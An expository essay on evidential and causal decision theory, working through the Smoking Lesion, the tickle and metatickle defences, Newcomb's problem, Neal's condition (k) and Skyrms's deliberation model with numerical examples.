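# Evidential Decision Theory and the Smoking Lesion: The Tickle and Metatickle Defences

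## The Smoking Lesion and the case against evidential decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how one ought to choose when unsure of the outcome. In most versions, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses the act with the highest total. The versions differ over which probability to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), uses the probability of the outcome given that one performs the act. The best act is then the one that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) emerged in the 1970s and early 1980s as a reaction to EDT. Its defenders hold that one should choose the act whose expected effects are best, and ignore whatever the act merely indicates.

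The difference doesn't matter for most decisions, since an act that is a sign of a good outcome is usually a sign of it because it helps cause that outcome. The problem cases for EDT are those in which an act is a sign of something bad but doesn't help cause it. The best-known example is the Smoking Lesion.

### The case

Philosophers now tend to use the wording of the Smoking Lesion from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), which Neal (2026) quotes at length in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She thinks that lung cancer is much more common among smokers, but that smoking doesn't cause it. Instead, a certain lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she is going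 to get cancer. Ahmed asks whether she should smoke and answers, "It seems clear that she should."

Neal adds that the correlation can be strong without being perfect, and that Susan must care much more about avoiding cancer than about smoking. Otherwise EDT and CDT would agree.

The reader has to set aside the fact that real cigarettes cause cancer. But the idea of a common cause has a real history. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, discuss it as the Fisher smoking hypothesis, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which a defective gene causes smoking and, separately, cancer.

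An older, similar case appears in a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In Schmidtz and Wright's retelling, Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of a heritable disease genetically linked to a taste for academic life, or Tom, who did not have the disease. Joe would like to be an academic. He reasons that if he goes into athletics instead, he is less likely to be Stu's son, and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since Joe's choice cannot change who his father is.

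Decisions of this kind are called medical Newcomb problems, after a puzzle described below. In each, an act and an illness have a common bodily cause, and the act does not cause the illness. The act (smoking, or going to graduate school) is a symptomatic act, meaning that it indicates the common cause without affecting it.

### Two formulas

Suppose there are two acts and two states of the world, $S_1$ and $S_2$. Write $D(A \,\&\, S)$ for how desirable it is to perform act $A$ when the state is $S$. In the form that Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives them, the evidential value $V$ and the causal value $U$ of an act are:

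$$V(A) = P(S_1 \mid A)\,D(A \,\&\, S_1) + P(S_2 \mid A)\,D(A \,\&\, S_2)$$

$$U(A) = P(S_1)\,D(A \,\&\, S_1) + P(S_2)\,D(A \,\&\, S_2)$$

The two lines differ only in that the first uses $P(S \mid A)$ where the second uses $P(S)$. $P(S)$ is how likely the agent thinks the state is overall. $P(S \mid A)$ is how likely she thinks it is, supposing she performs $A$, and it equals $P(S \,\&\, A)/P(A)$.

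An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows the appeal of the conditional version. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Conditional probabilities correct this mistake, because the probability of passing is higher given that he studies than given that he doesn't.

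A causal decision theorist has to repair it differently, by using only states that the agent's acts don't affect. "I will pass" doesn't qualify, because studying affects whether it is true. She can instead use "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't", since studying has no effect on whether that is true. The philosopher David Lewis called such states dependency hypotheses. Each is a full description of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend on her acts.

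So EDT gives the right answer in the student's case without mentioning causes, which is a large part of its appeal. But conditional probabilities also reflect connections between events that don't influence each other. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more probable, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

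### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate how this seems to go wrong for Susan. Half of all people have the lesion. A strong desire to smoke has probability 0.9 in people with the lesion and 0.1 in people without it. People smoke with probability 0.8 if they have this desire and 0.2 if they don't, and the lesion affects smoking only through the desire. Cancer has probability 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it, whether or not the person smokes. Smoking is worth +10 to everyone, and cancer −100.

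First, how often do people with the lesion smoke? Some have the desire and some don't, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For people without the lesion it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Since the two groups are the same size, 74% of smokers have the lesion and 26% of non-smokers do. That gives the two conditional probabilities EDT needs:

- P(cancer | smoke) = 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692
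- P(cancer | abstain) = 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.308

The unconditional probability of cancer, which CDT needs, is 0.5. (Cancer can serve as the state here because nothing Susan does affects it.) The scores are then:

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 − 100 × 0.692 = −59.2 | 10 − 100 × 0.5 = −40 |
| Abstain | −100 × 0.308 = −30.8 | −100 × 0.5 = −50 |

EDT favours abstaining by 28.4 points, and CDT favours smoking by 10. CDT's 10-point margin is the pleasure of smoking, and it would be the same whatever probability Susan gave to cancer, because CDT uses that probability for both smoking and abstaining.

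Statisticians would call the gap between the columns confounding, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) treats the case that way. Comparing smokers with non-smokers in this population would show cancer rates of 69.2% and 30.8%. An experiment that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain would show 50% in both groups. In Sjölander's terms, an EDT agent maximises her expected utility conditional on the act, as in the first comparison, while a CDT agent maximises the utility she would expect if something set the act from outside, as in the second. The second comparison seems to be the one that answers Susan's question, because her risk is 0.9 if she has the lesion and 0.1 if she doesn't, whether or not she smokes. Abstaining would lose her 10 points and lower her estimate of her risk without lowering the risk itself.

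In *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981), Lewis made this a general charge, writing that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Under such a policy, the agent arranges to receive good news about matters she can't control. *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* (Gallow 2020) presents the complaint as being that EDT favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives.

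Jeffrey had a partial answer, which Gallow also quotes, that when the news is about your own act, you make the news. Susan does make it true that she smokes or that she doesn't. But the news that moves her score from −59.2 to −30.8 is about the lesion, and her choice doesn't affect whether she has it.

### Newcomb's problem

The puzzle that gave medical Newcomb problems their name is older than the Smoking Lesion. The physicist William Newcomb thought of it and Nozick put it into print in the same 1969 paper. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. An opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that you would take that box alone. You know all this, and you know that the predictor is reliable, say 90% reliable whichever choice people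 make. The payoffs in dollars are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000, so EDT favours taking one box. Under CDT, the predictor has already acted and the contents of the box are fixed. In each column of the table, the bottom row (taking both) pays 1,000 dollars more, so one should take both.

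Schmidtz and Wright put the Fisher hypothesis into exactly this table, with health in place of the million and the pleasure of smoking in place of the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, do something similar with formal models of the agents' beliefs. Their causal agent's model of Newcomb's problem becomes her model of the Smoking Lesion "with mere renaming", and their evidential agent abstains from smoking for the same reason that she takes one box. Side by side, with the numbers used above, the two cases look like this:

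| | Smoking Lesion | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The lesion | Whatever about the chooser the predictor went by |
| State the act cannot affect | Cancer or no cancer | Opaque box full or empty |
| Small gain, certain either way | 10 (smoking) | 1,000 (the second box) |
| Large stake | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Difference the act makes to the probability of the good state | 0.384 | 0.8 |
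| Difference at which EDT gives up the small gain | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The last row is the small gain divided by the large stake. EDT and CDT disagree whenever the evidential link is stronger than this ratio. The ratio is very low for the boxes, and Neal points out that a predictor who is right slightly more than 50.05% of the time already provides a strong enough link.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third decision theory, on which the two cases need different models because a forecast of your choice depends on how you decide in a way that a lesion does not. For EDT and CDT, though, the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

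### Why the medical case is the sharper objection

Although the arithmetic is the same in both problems, critics of EDT use the lesion as well as Newcomb's problem because people judge the answers differently. In both cases, critics argue that EDT is wrong because it tells the agent to do something irrational. In Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist can reply that taking one box is rational, and plenty of people agree. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports Nozick's remark that people "divide almost evenly" on the problem, and that when Martin Gardner put it to his readers, they favoured one box by 5 to 2.

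Hardly anyone defends EDT by arguing that Susan should abstain. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* (2021), says almost everyone agrees that "don't smoke" is the wrong advice, and Neal knows of nobody who rejects Ahmed's verdict. These are philosophers' impressions of their field, not survey results, but they come from people who disagree about much else. An evidentialist who accepts the verdict has to attack the first premise by showing that EDT does not tell Susan to abstain.

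In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box mostly leave with a million dollars, and they like to ask those who take both, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The question is troubling for someone who has left with only 1,000 dollars. Neal tries the same taunt on the Smoking Lesion. A healthy non-smoker asks a smoker with cancer why, if she is so smart, she is dying. The smoker can reply that she has the lesion through no fault of her own, and that the non-smoker gave up a pleasure for nothing. That seems a complete answer, even though non-smokers do better on average (by 28.4 points in the example above). So anyone who takes one box because one-boxers end up rich, but would smoke in Susan's place, needs to explain why good average results matter in Newcomb's problem and not in the Smoking Lesion.

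The medical case also relies on less exotic assumptions than Newcomb's problem, because a gene with two effects is ordinary enough to take seriously without argument. Ahmed dismisses Newcomb's problem as a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal disputes this, and Schwarz thinks it is enough for someone to *believe* that a predictor has forecast her choice.

The intuition that Susan should smoke holds only if she is sure that smoking does not cause cancer. Schmidtz and Wright observe that we know abstaining is a mistake only because the story stipulates that smoking is harmless. Someone who suspects that smoking might cause cancer has an excellent reason to abstain, by CDT's standards too.

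### Screening off

Whether EDT really does tell Susan to abstain depends on what else she knows. The useful notion here is screening off. One fact, $T$, screens off another, $A$, from a third, $S$, when learning $A$ makes no difference to the probability of $S$ once $T$ is known:

$$P(S \mid A \,\&\, T) = P(S \mid T)$$

A falling barometer is evidence of a storm. But if you have already heard the exact air pressure on the radio, looking at the barometer gives you no further evidence about the storm, because the pressure was the only thing connecting the two. This is what it means to say that the pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm.

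In the same way, the lesion screens off smoking from cancer. Given the lesion, the probability of cancer is 0.9 whether or not Susan smokes. If a scan showed that she had the lesion, EDT would score smoking at 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining at −90, so it would recommend smoking. If the scan showed no lesion, the scores would be 0 and −10, and EDT would again recommend smoking. It recommends abstaining only when she doesn't know whether she has the lesion and her own choice is her best evidence about it. She has no scan, but Ellery Eells and others replied that knowledge of her own desires may serve the same purpose.

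## How knowing one's own desires could break the correlation

In the worked example, the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a strong desire to smoke. Susan can presumably tell whether she has that desire. If so, when she applies EDT she should use probabilities that take into account what she knows about her desire, and these differ a good deal from the figures for the whole population.

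In a group of 1,000 people with the example's proportions, 450 of the 500 with the lesion have the desire, as do 50 of the 500 without it. So if Susan notices the desire, she should be 90% sure that she has the lesion, which puts her probability of cancer at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. People with the desire smoke 80% of the time whether or not they have the lesion, so 360 of the 450 with the lesion smoke, and 40 of the 50 without it. Of these people with the desire, 90% of the 400 who smoke have the lesion, and so do 90% of the 100 who abstain. Susan's probability of cancer is therefore 0.82 whether or not she smokes.

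The same reasoning gives 0.18 if she notices that she lacks the desire. EDT's scores are then:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Susan ignores her desires | −59.2 | −30.8 |
| She notices the desire | 10 − 82 = −72 | −82 |
| She notices its absence | 10 − 18 = −8 | −18 |

EDT now favours smoking by 10 points whether or not Susan finds that she has the desire, the same margin as CDT. It favoured abstaining before because 80% of smokers have the desire and only 20% of abstainers do, so smoking was evidence of the desire. Finding that she has the desire is still bad news, but she learns it before she chooses, and abstaining wouldn't make her any less likely to have it.

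Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, traces the name to a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem, in which the chooser feels a tickle in his left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Someone who feels that tickle doesn't need his own choice as evidence that the million is there.

Neal finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever". He suspects that people think Susan should smoke simply because smoking won't give her cancer, and that evidentialists thought of the tickle afterwards, to keep causes out of the explanation. He may be right about people's motives, but that doesn't change how EDT scores her options. He also takes up Ahmed's more awkward objection that someone who can feel the tickle isn't in a real Smoking Lesion case. A critic of EDT can then ask for a case with no tickle, though Eells argued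 that a rational agent never faces one.

### Eells's general argument

Ellery Eells first published the argument in 1981. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), developed it at length and concluded that EDT gives the same prescriptions as CDT, both in the supposed counterexamples and in general. He didn't rely on a craving that one can feel. His sign was a proposition, $T$, stating what the agent's own beliefs and desires are, including how much she values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is. This is the metatickle. The argument makes three assumptions:

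- The common cause leads a rational agent to the symptomatic act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make this act the best one.
- She believes that it works this way.
- When she decides, she knows what her beliefs and desires are.

The agent's beliefs about how the lesion works matter because EDT uses her own probabilities. If she were wrong about the lesion, her choice would still be rational given what she believed.

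Khan sets out the derivation. Let $C$ be the common cause, $A$ the act and $S$ the illness. Imagine two people with exactly the same beliefs and desires, only one of whom has the lesion. If the lesion can work only through beliefs and desires, they are equally likely to smoke:

$$P(A \mid T \,\&\, C) = P(A \mid T \,\&\, \text{not-}C)$$

Both sides must then equal $P(A \mid T)$, and Bayes' theorem turns the relation around:

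$$P(C \mid A \,\&\, T) = \frac{P(A \mid C \,\&\, T)\,P(C \mid T)}{P(A \mid T)} = P(C \mid T)$$

So for someone who knows $T$, smoking is no evidence of the lesion. And since smoking has no connection with cancer except through the lesion, it is no evidence of cancer either:

$$P(S \mid A \,\&\, T) = P(S \mid T)$$

$T$ screens off the act from the illness. Susan already knows $T$, so the conditional probability in EDT's formula equals the unconditional one in CDT's, and the two theories give every act the same score.

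### How well does she have to know herself?

David Lewis accepted the tickle defence for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise the partly rational. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis describes an agent who "cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires before he acts". Such an agent may still face a Newcomb problem.

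Suppose Susan's sense of whether she has the desire is right 90% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the lesion or to whether she smokes. If she senses the desire, the probability that she really has it is 0.97 if she smokes and 0.69 if she abstains. With her numbers, EDT then scores smoking at −70.3 and abstaining at −62.3, so it again recommends abstaining. Her introspection would have to be right slightly more than 95% of the time for EDT to recommend smoking, and this threshold would be higher if she cared more about avoiding cancer.

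Huttegger replies to Lewis that CDT is also demanding for ordinary people, who have to identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship. He argues that to compare the theories as guides, we should take the best version of each and assume the agent can use it. This seems fair as a general policy, but the two theories require different things of Susan. If she enjoys smoking and is sure that it is harmless, CDT recommends smoking no matter how badly she misjudges her cravings. Moreover, Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Eells as saying that a decision theory should ideally apply to less sophisticated agents, not just ideal ones.

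Ahmed suggests that an agent couldn't apply EDT without knowing her own beliefs and desires. Huttegger cites a similar remark by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who found it unclear how people could act on beliefs to which they had no introspective access. Stalnaker added that this access need not be conscious, since a person can have unconscious beliefs about her beliefs.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* (EDC, ch. 4), thinks Ahmed's suggestion is confused. EDT requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value, given the beliefs and desires she actually has. She can do that without knowing what they are, much as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. The axioms behind Jeffrey's theory don't imply that an agent knows her own beliefs and desires either. If Schwarz is right, evidentialists can't infer self-knowledge from the fact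 that an agent follows EDT, and have to defend it as an extra assumption.

Ahmed also suggests that an agent who doesn't know about her desire will learn of it by deliberating. As she decides to smoke, she becomes confident that she will smoke, and infers that she has the desire. Schwarz objects that she learns this either too late or too early. If she is already certain that she will smoke, she has made up her mind, and the expected value of abstaining is undefined because it is conditional on something with probability zero. If she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news.

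### Smoking Lesion 2

Schwarz's Smoking Lesion 2 fills in the details of the original case to show what EDT might recommend to someone who doesn't know her own desires. You believe that a gene causes cancer and, separately, an overwhelming desire to smoke. People with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than abstain and stay healthy. People without it have at most a weak desire to smoke. You don't have the gene but don't know that, and your preferences are the same as Susan's.

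Schwarz designed the case so that everyone in it can behave rationally by EDT's standards. Suppose smoking is worth 200 to people with the gene, and the other numbers are the same as in Susan's case, with the gene replacing the lesion. People with the gene will smoke, since even with cancer they come out 100 points ahead. So if you abstain, you can be sure that you don't have the gene. If smoking would make you equally sure that you do have it, smoking scores 10 − 90 = −80 under EDT and abstaining scores −10. CDT recommends smoking, because you don't have the gene whether or not you smoke, and smoking is worth 10 to you.

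You couldn't work out these scores yourself, because you don't know that smoking is worth only 10 to you. Schwarz doesn't see this as a problem, since EDT doesn't require you to work them out. He admits that he isn't fully convinced the case is coherent. It is certainly odd that you have no idea whether you would give up your health for cigarettes. Many psychological theories allow for unknown desires, as Schwarz says, but a desire strong enough to outweigh cancer would be hard to overlook.

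Ahmed also has a fallback argument that needs less self-knowledge. Suppose EDT tells you to abstain. Suppose you also know that smoking is worse news for you than abstaining, and that if you abstain, you will do so for that reason. When you decide to abstain, you learn only that you did so because smoking was worse news. That may show that you tend to follow EDT, but it isn't evidence about whether you have the gene. So smoking isn't worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the assumption that EDT tells you to abstain.

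Schwarz isn't sure he follows this reasoning, and he points out that it doesn't cover Smoking Lesion 2. In that case you don't know whether smoking is worse news for you, because it would be better news for someone with the gene, even allowing for the cancer. Abstaining for Ahmed's reason would tell you something about the gene, because only a person without the overwhelming desire would have that reason. Ahmed might reply that the case is unrealistic, but Schwarz thinks a coherent case in which EDT gives clearly bad advice is a problem for the theory even if it is unrealistic.

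An AI system might not have Susan's difficulty. *Exploiting EDT*, a forum post by Benya_Fallenstein (2014), argues that such a system would know its own utility function and so would act correctly in the Smoking Lesion. The post also describes a researcher who can predict what an EDT trading program will do, and who learns whether a scandal is about to cost the program 150 million dollars. The researcher asks the program for 100 million dollars only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program won't pay. The program pays, since refusing would mean that there was a scandal. In a comment, Abram Demski considers whether the tickle defence would stop the program from paying. If the program could predict its own answer, refusing might no longer be evidence of a scandal. But suppose it has a built-in rule to do something else whenever it can prove what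 it will do. Then it can't foresee whether the rule will be triggered, so it can't predict its answer, and the defence fails even though the program knows its utility function perfectly.

### When the decision isn't carried out

Self-knowledge helps only if the lesion works through beliefs and desires. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the lesion also affects whether people carry out their intentions. Someone with the lesion might decide to abstain and then smoke anyway. Even if Susan knew exactly what she believed and wanted, smoking would still be evidence that she had the lesion.

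Ahmed replies that in this version Susan can only choose whether to *try* to smoke, not whether to smoke. Trying is no evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends that she try. Schwarz agrees, and it is hard to see what a decision theory should evaluate other than trying if the agent doesn't fully control what happens after she decides.

Armendt's *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) discusses a different answer from Eells, using another of van Fraassen's cases. Two prisoners can each inform on the other or keep quiet. Informing gets a prisoner a shorter sentence whatever the other does, but each expects the other to choose as he does. Either might also slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and if one slips, the other probably does too. A prisoner can't learn anything about these slips from knowing his own beliefs and desires, so what he ends up doing is still evidence of what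 the other does. Eells and Elliott Sober replied in 1986 that a rational agent should treat the direction of any slip as random. If he thinks something will bring his act into line with the other prisoner's however he deliberates, there is little point in his using decision theory.

Armendt agrees about the extreme case, in which the agent will end up doing the same thing whatever he decides. But correlated slips needn't be that powerful. Even if the prisoner usually does what he chooses, so that deliberating is clearly worthwhile, EDT may still give him the wrong advice. Ahmed's answer handles this case better. If EDT evaluates choices, the slips don't matter, because Armendt grants, for the sake of argument, that once a prisoner knows his own beliefs and desires, his choice is no evidence about the other prisoner.

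### A lesion that affects the decision rule

A lesion could also make people smoke by affecting which decision theory they follow. Eells denied that this could happen to rational people. In a passage that Khan quotes, Eells says that a rational agent will expect whatever made her rational, such as her training and genes, to influence her decision rule far more than the common cause does.

Neal quotes a separate argument from Ahmed. In any realistic version of the case, the lesion also causes smoking among people who have never heard of it. Those people would make the same choice under EDT as under CDT, so switching them from one theory to the other wouldn't make them smoke more. The lesion must therefore cause smoking in some other way.

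Neal accepts this for the case Ahmed has in mind, but tells a story where it doesn't apply. Everyone once mistakenly believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it. Everyone also wanted to smoke, though much less than they wanted to avoid cancer. Some smoked and some didn't. Later, researchers found that there really was a correlation, and a randomised trial showed that smoking wasn't the cause. Interviews found no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and non-smokers. The only explanation left seems to be that a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking.

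In this story Susan has no tickle to notice before she chooses. She has the same beliefs and desires as everyone else, so she can't learn from them whether she has the lesion, and her choice is the first sign of it. EDT seems to recommend that she abstain. Neal thinks she should smoke, as in the ordinary case. He asks whether you would try to avoid cancer by doing something you thought was foolish if you noticed that people who made sensible decisions got cancer more often than people who made foolish ones.

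Neal concedes that the story is implausible, though not much more so than the usual one. He replies to Eells that a general disposition to be rational wouldn't be enough to rule it out. Everyone would also have to have reached the right view about EDT and CDT, and the debate over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can be wrong about this for decades.

Sjölander's causal diagram of the Smoking Lesion shows what Eells and Ahmed deny. The diagram has one variable for the agent's decision theory and another for her subjective model of the world, and no arrow runs from the lesion to either. For anyone who follows EDT or CDT, those two variables determine the act, so the lesion can affect smoking only among people who follow neither theory. Sjölander says that leaving out the arrows may be reasonable, but that the framework doesn't require it. Neal's story adds the arrow from the lesion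 to the decision theory.

An evidentialist could reply that Susan should count her decision rule among the things she knows about herself. If she knows that she follows EDT, she already knows that she probably lacks the lesion, and abstaining would give her no further evidence of it. EDT would then recommend smoking, so the correlation in Neal's story couldn't last among evidentialists who reasoned this way. But Neal allows that people may follow their rule unconsciously, and someone who is still torn between EDT and CDT has no settled rule to know.

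Huttegger says that an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she considers correct. He argues that when full knowledge of her attitudes doesn't screen off her act, she must think that hidden factors are influencing her, and so can't see herself as acting with integrity. Yet Neal's Susan, who is in this position, seems to meet the definition, because she follows the rule she considers correct, even though the lesion has influenced which rule that is.

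### When neither act is better in both states

Eells later described an agent who calculates the value of each act, notices which way she is leaning, and recalculates until nothing changes. Sobel grants, for the sake of argument, that this process always ends with her acts being no evidence about states they can't affect, but he argues that she may still end up doing the wrong thing.

In Sobel's Popcorn Problem, you are in a cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. You also believe that whenever there is popcorn, and only then, the word POPCORN flashes on the screen too fast for you to notice, and that you are so suggestible that you will almost certainly go to buy some if it flashes and stay if it doesn't. Going is best if there is popcorn and worst if there isn't. Since you are nearly sure that there isn't, you should stay, and CDT agrees. But going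 would be a near-certain sign that there is popcorn, so EDT favours going. As you lean towards going, you become more confident that there is popcorn, which makes going look even better. By the end, you are nearly sure that there is popcorn whether you go or not. Your act is then no longer evidence about the popcorn, but only because your deliberation has led you to a belief that you had no good reason to adopt.

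In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, Sobel (1991) argues that even ideal agents who follow the two theories would act differently in some cases of this kind. The trouble arises because the best act depends on whether there is popcorn. It doesn't affect Susan, who is better off smoking whatever probability of cancer she ends up with, or Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes pays more either way.

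## Does the same reasoning lead to two boxes in Newcomb's problem?

Eells thought that the same reasoning leads to taking both boxes. The predictor must forecast the choice from something about the chooser, and Eells assumed that this too could lead a rational person to a choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows those, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, so EDT agrees with CDT and rates taking both boxes 1,000 dollars better than taking only the opaque one.

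Ahmed accepts the tickle defence in the medical cases, so on his view an evidentialist smokes, but he still thinks she should take one box in Newcomb's problem. These positions are consistent only if self-knowledge screens off the choice from the lesion in the Smoking Lesion but not from the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

### What the predictor might be tracking

Susan can notice her desire before she starts thinking about whether to smoke. Among people who share it, smokers have the lesion no more often than abstainers. Tomas faces the two boxes in Khan's telling of the problem. Suppose that half of the people with exactly his beliefs and desires take one box and half take both, and that the predictor is right about 90% of each half. Even if Tomas knew his beliefs and desires perfectly, the million would still have probability 0.9 if he takes one box and 0.1 if he takes both. This could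 happen if the predictor can tell how people's deliberation will turn out, as well as what they believe and want when they begin.

Ahmed describes a case like this in a passage on the Prisoner's Dilemma that Neal quotes. Alice and Bob each decide whether to take 1,000 dollars at the other's expense, and each thinks the other will probably decide the same way. If they share an inclination to take the money, Alice can notice hers, and her decision is then no further evidence about Bob. But suppose they share "a chancy mechanism of deliberation" instead. Alice can't predict her decision from her initial beliefs and desires, or from the way she is leaning halfway through. She finds out only by deciding, so until then she must treat either decision as evidence that Bob will decide the same way.

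Eells would presumably answer that rational people with the same beliefs and desires choose alike, so if some take one box and others take both, somebody has made a mistake. That may be true, but a predictor can also predict who will make that mistake.

Neal finds Ahmed's position odd, since Ahmed had denied that a lesion could cause smoking by affecting people's decision rules. But the two claims seem compatible. Ahmed's reason was that the lesion also affects people who have never heard of it. A predictor only has to forecast the choices of people who know about the boxes, and how they reason about the boxes is an obvious basis for the forecast.

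### Neal's condition (k)

Neal makes this difference part of the definition of Newcomb's problem. His condition (k) says that nothing a participant knows while deliberating should rationally change her probability that the predictor is right, given either choice. Write $C$ for "the prediction is correct", $A_1$ and $A_2$ for taking one box and taking both, $R$ for the predictor's reliability and $B$ for everything she knows:

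$$P(C \mid A_1 \,\&\, B) = P(C \mid A_2 \,\&\, B) = R$$

$B$ can include that she has a headache, that she hated her decision theory course, or that she is currently leaning towards one box. It would also include the metatickle. So if (k) holds with $R$ = 0.9, EDT recommends one box however well she knows herself. She then faces a true Newcomb problem, in which her act remains evidence about what is in the box whatever she learns by reflection.

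Eells could complain that this settles the matter by stipulation. The useful question is then whether (k) could ever hold for a sensible person. It is easy to find situations where (k) fails. In one that Neal discusses, a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studied philosophy, and that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, so her choice is no evidence about what is in it, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

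To get closer to (k), Neal imagines a predictor who sorts people into categories and predicts each person's choice from how others in the same category have chosen. In one calculation, the predictor is right 70% of the time, and participants know something about themselves that the predictor doesn't, such as whether they have a headache. If this private fact divides people into two equal groups, members of both should still think the predictor 70% reliable. If the split is 80 to 20, someone in the smaller group should think the predictor only about 56% reliable. Condition (k) then fails, but 56% is far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one box.

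These figures depend on what participants assume about how other people choose. They also concern facts like headaches, whereas Eells relied on complete knowledge of the beliefs and desires that produce the decision. Neal replies that such knowledge makes choices independent of predictions only if all the participants are perfectly rational. In that case they would all choose the same way, and predicting them would be trivial. He thinks that in any version of the problem worth discussing, much of the predictor's skill lies in guessing which decision rule each person will use, whether or not it is the right one.

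Neal thinks one should take both boxes because CDT is right, and he denies that EDT gives the same advice. Part of his case is an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which the predictor bases its prediction on a gene and a test can reveal which variant you have. Pollock argues that you would take both boxes after either result, so you should take both without the test. Ahmed replies that you face a different problem before the test, because your choice is then still evidence of what is in the opaque box.

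The expected values give Ahmed's reply some support. Suppose half of all people have each variant. Someone who takes the test and then takes both boxes gets 501,000 dollars on average, while by EDT's calculation, taking one box without the test is worth 900,000. So an evidentialist would rather not know. The same is true of Susan, who scores −40 on average if she notices whether she has the desire, and −30.8 if she could abstain without knowing. But she can hardly avoid noticing a strong craving, whereas Tomas might have to seek out the self-knowledge that would make him take both boxes, and by EDT's standards he may have a reason not to.

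### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Eells's argument concerns an agent who already has the relevant self-knowledge when she chooses. Armendt notes that she may gain this knowledge by observing her own deliberation. If so, her beliefs change as she deliberates, and we need to ask where that process ends.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms published a model of this in 1982, which Huttegger sets out in detail. It is an example of deliberational dynamics, a model of how an agent's probabilities for her own acts change as she thinks a decision through. Let $p$ be Tomas's act probability for taking both boxes, meaning his degree of belief, while deliberating, that he will take both. Skyrms's law of motion is:

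$$\frac{dp}{dt} \;\begin{cases} > 0 & \text{if } V(A_2) > V(A_1) \\ < 0 & \text{if } V(A_2) < V(A_1) \\ = 0 & \text{if } V(A_2) = V(A_1) \end{cases}$$

Tomas knows he follows EDT and treats the acts' current values as his best estimates of their final values, so he becomes more confident that he will choose whichever act currently looks better.

As before, EDT favours one box when $d$, the probability of the million given one box minus its probability given both, is above 0.001, and both boxes when $d$ is below that. If $d$ stayed at 0.8 throughout, EDT would always favour one box, and Tomas would become certain of taking it. But this leaves out the metatickle, since on Eells's view Tomas's choice should become weaker evidence as he learns about himself. Skyrms therefore assumed that $d$ shrinks continuously to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so that when Tomas is almost certain what he will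 do, he would learn almost nothing from doing it.

The formula $d = 3.2p(1-p)$ is invented for illustration, but it has the right shape. The gap is 0.8 when Tomas is undecided and zero when he is certain. It equals 0.001 when $p$ is about 0.0003 or 0.9997.

| Probability of taking both boxes | Gap $d$ | EDT favours | What happens to $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, below 0.0003 | Below 0.001 | Both boxes | Rises to 0.0003 |
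| Between 0.0003 and 0.9997 | Above 0.001 | One box | Falls to 0.0003 |
| Above 0.9997, below 1 | Below 0.001 | Both boxes | Rises to 1 |

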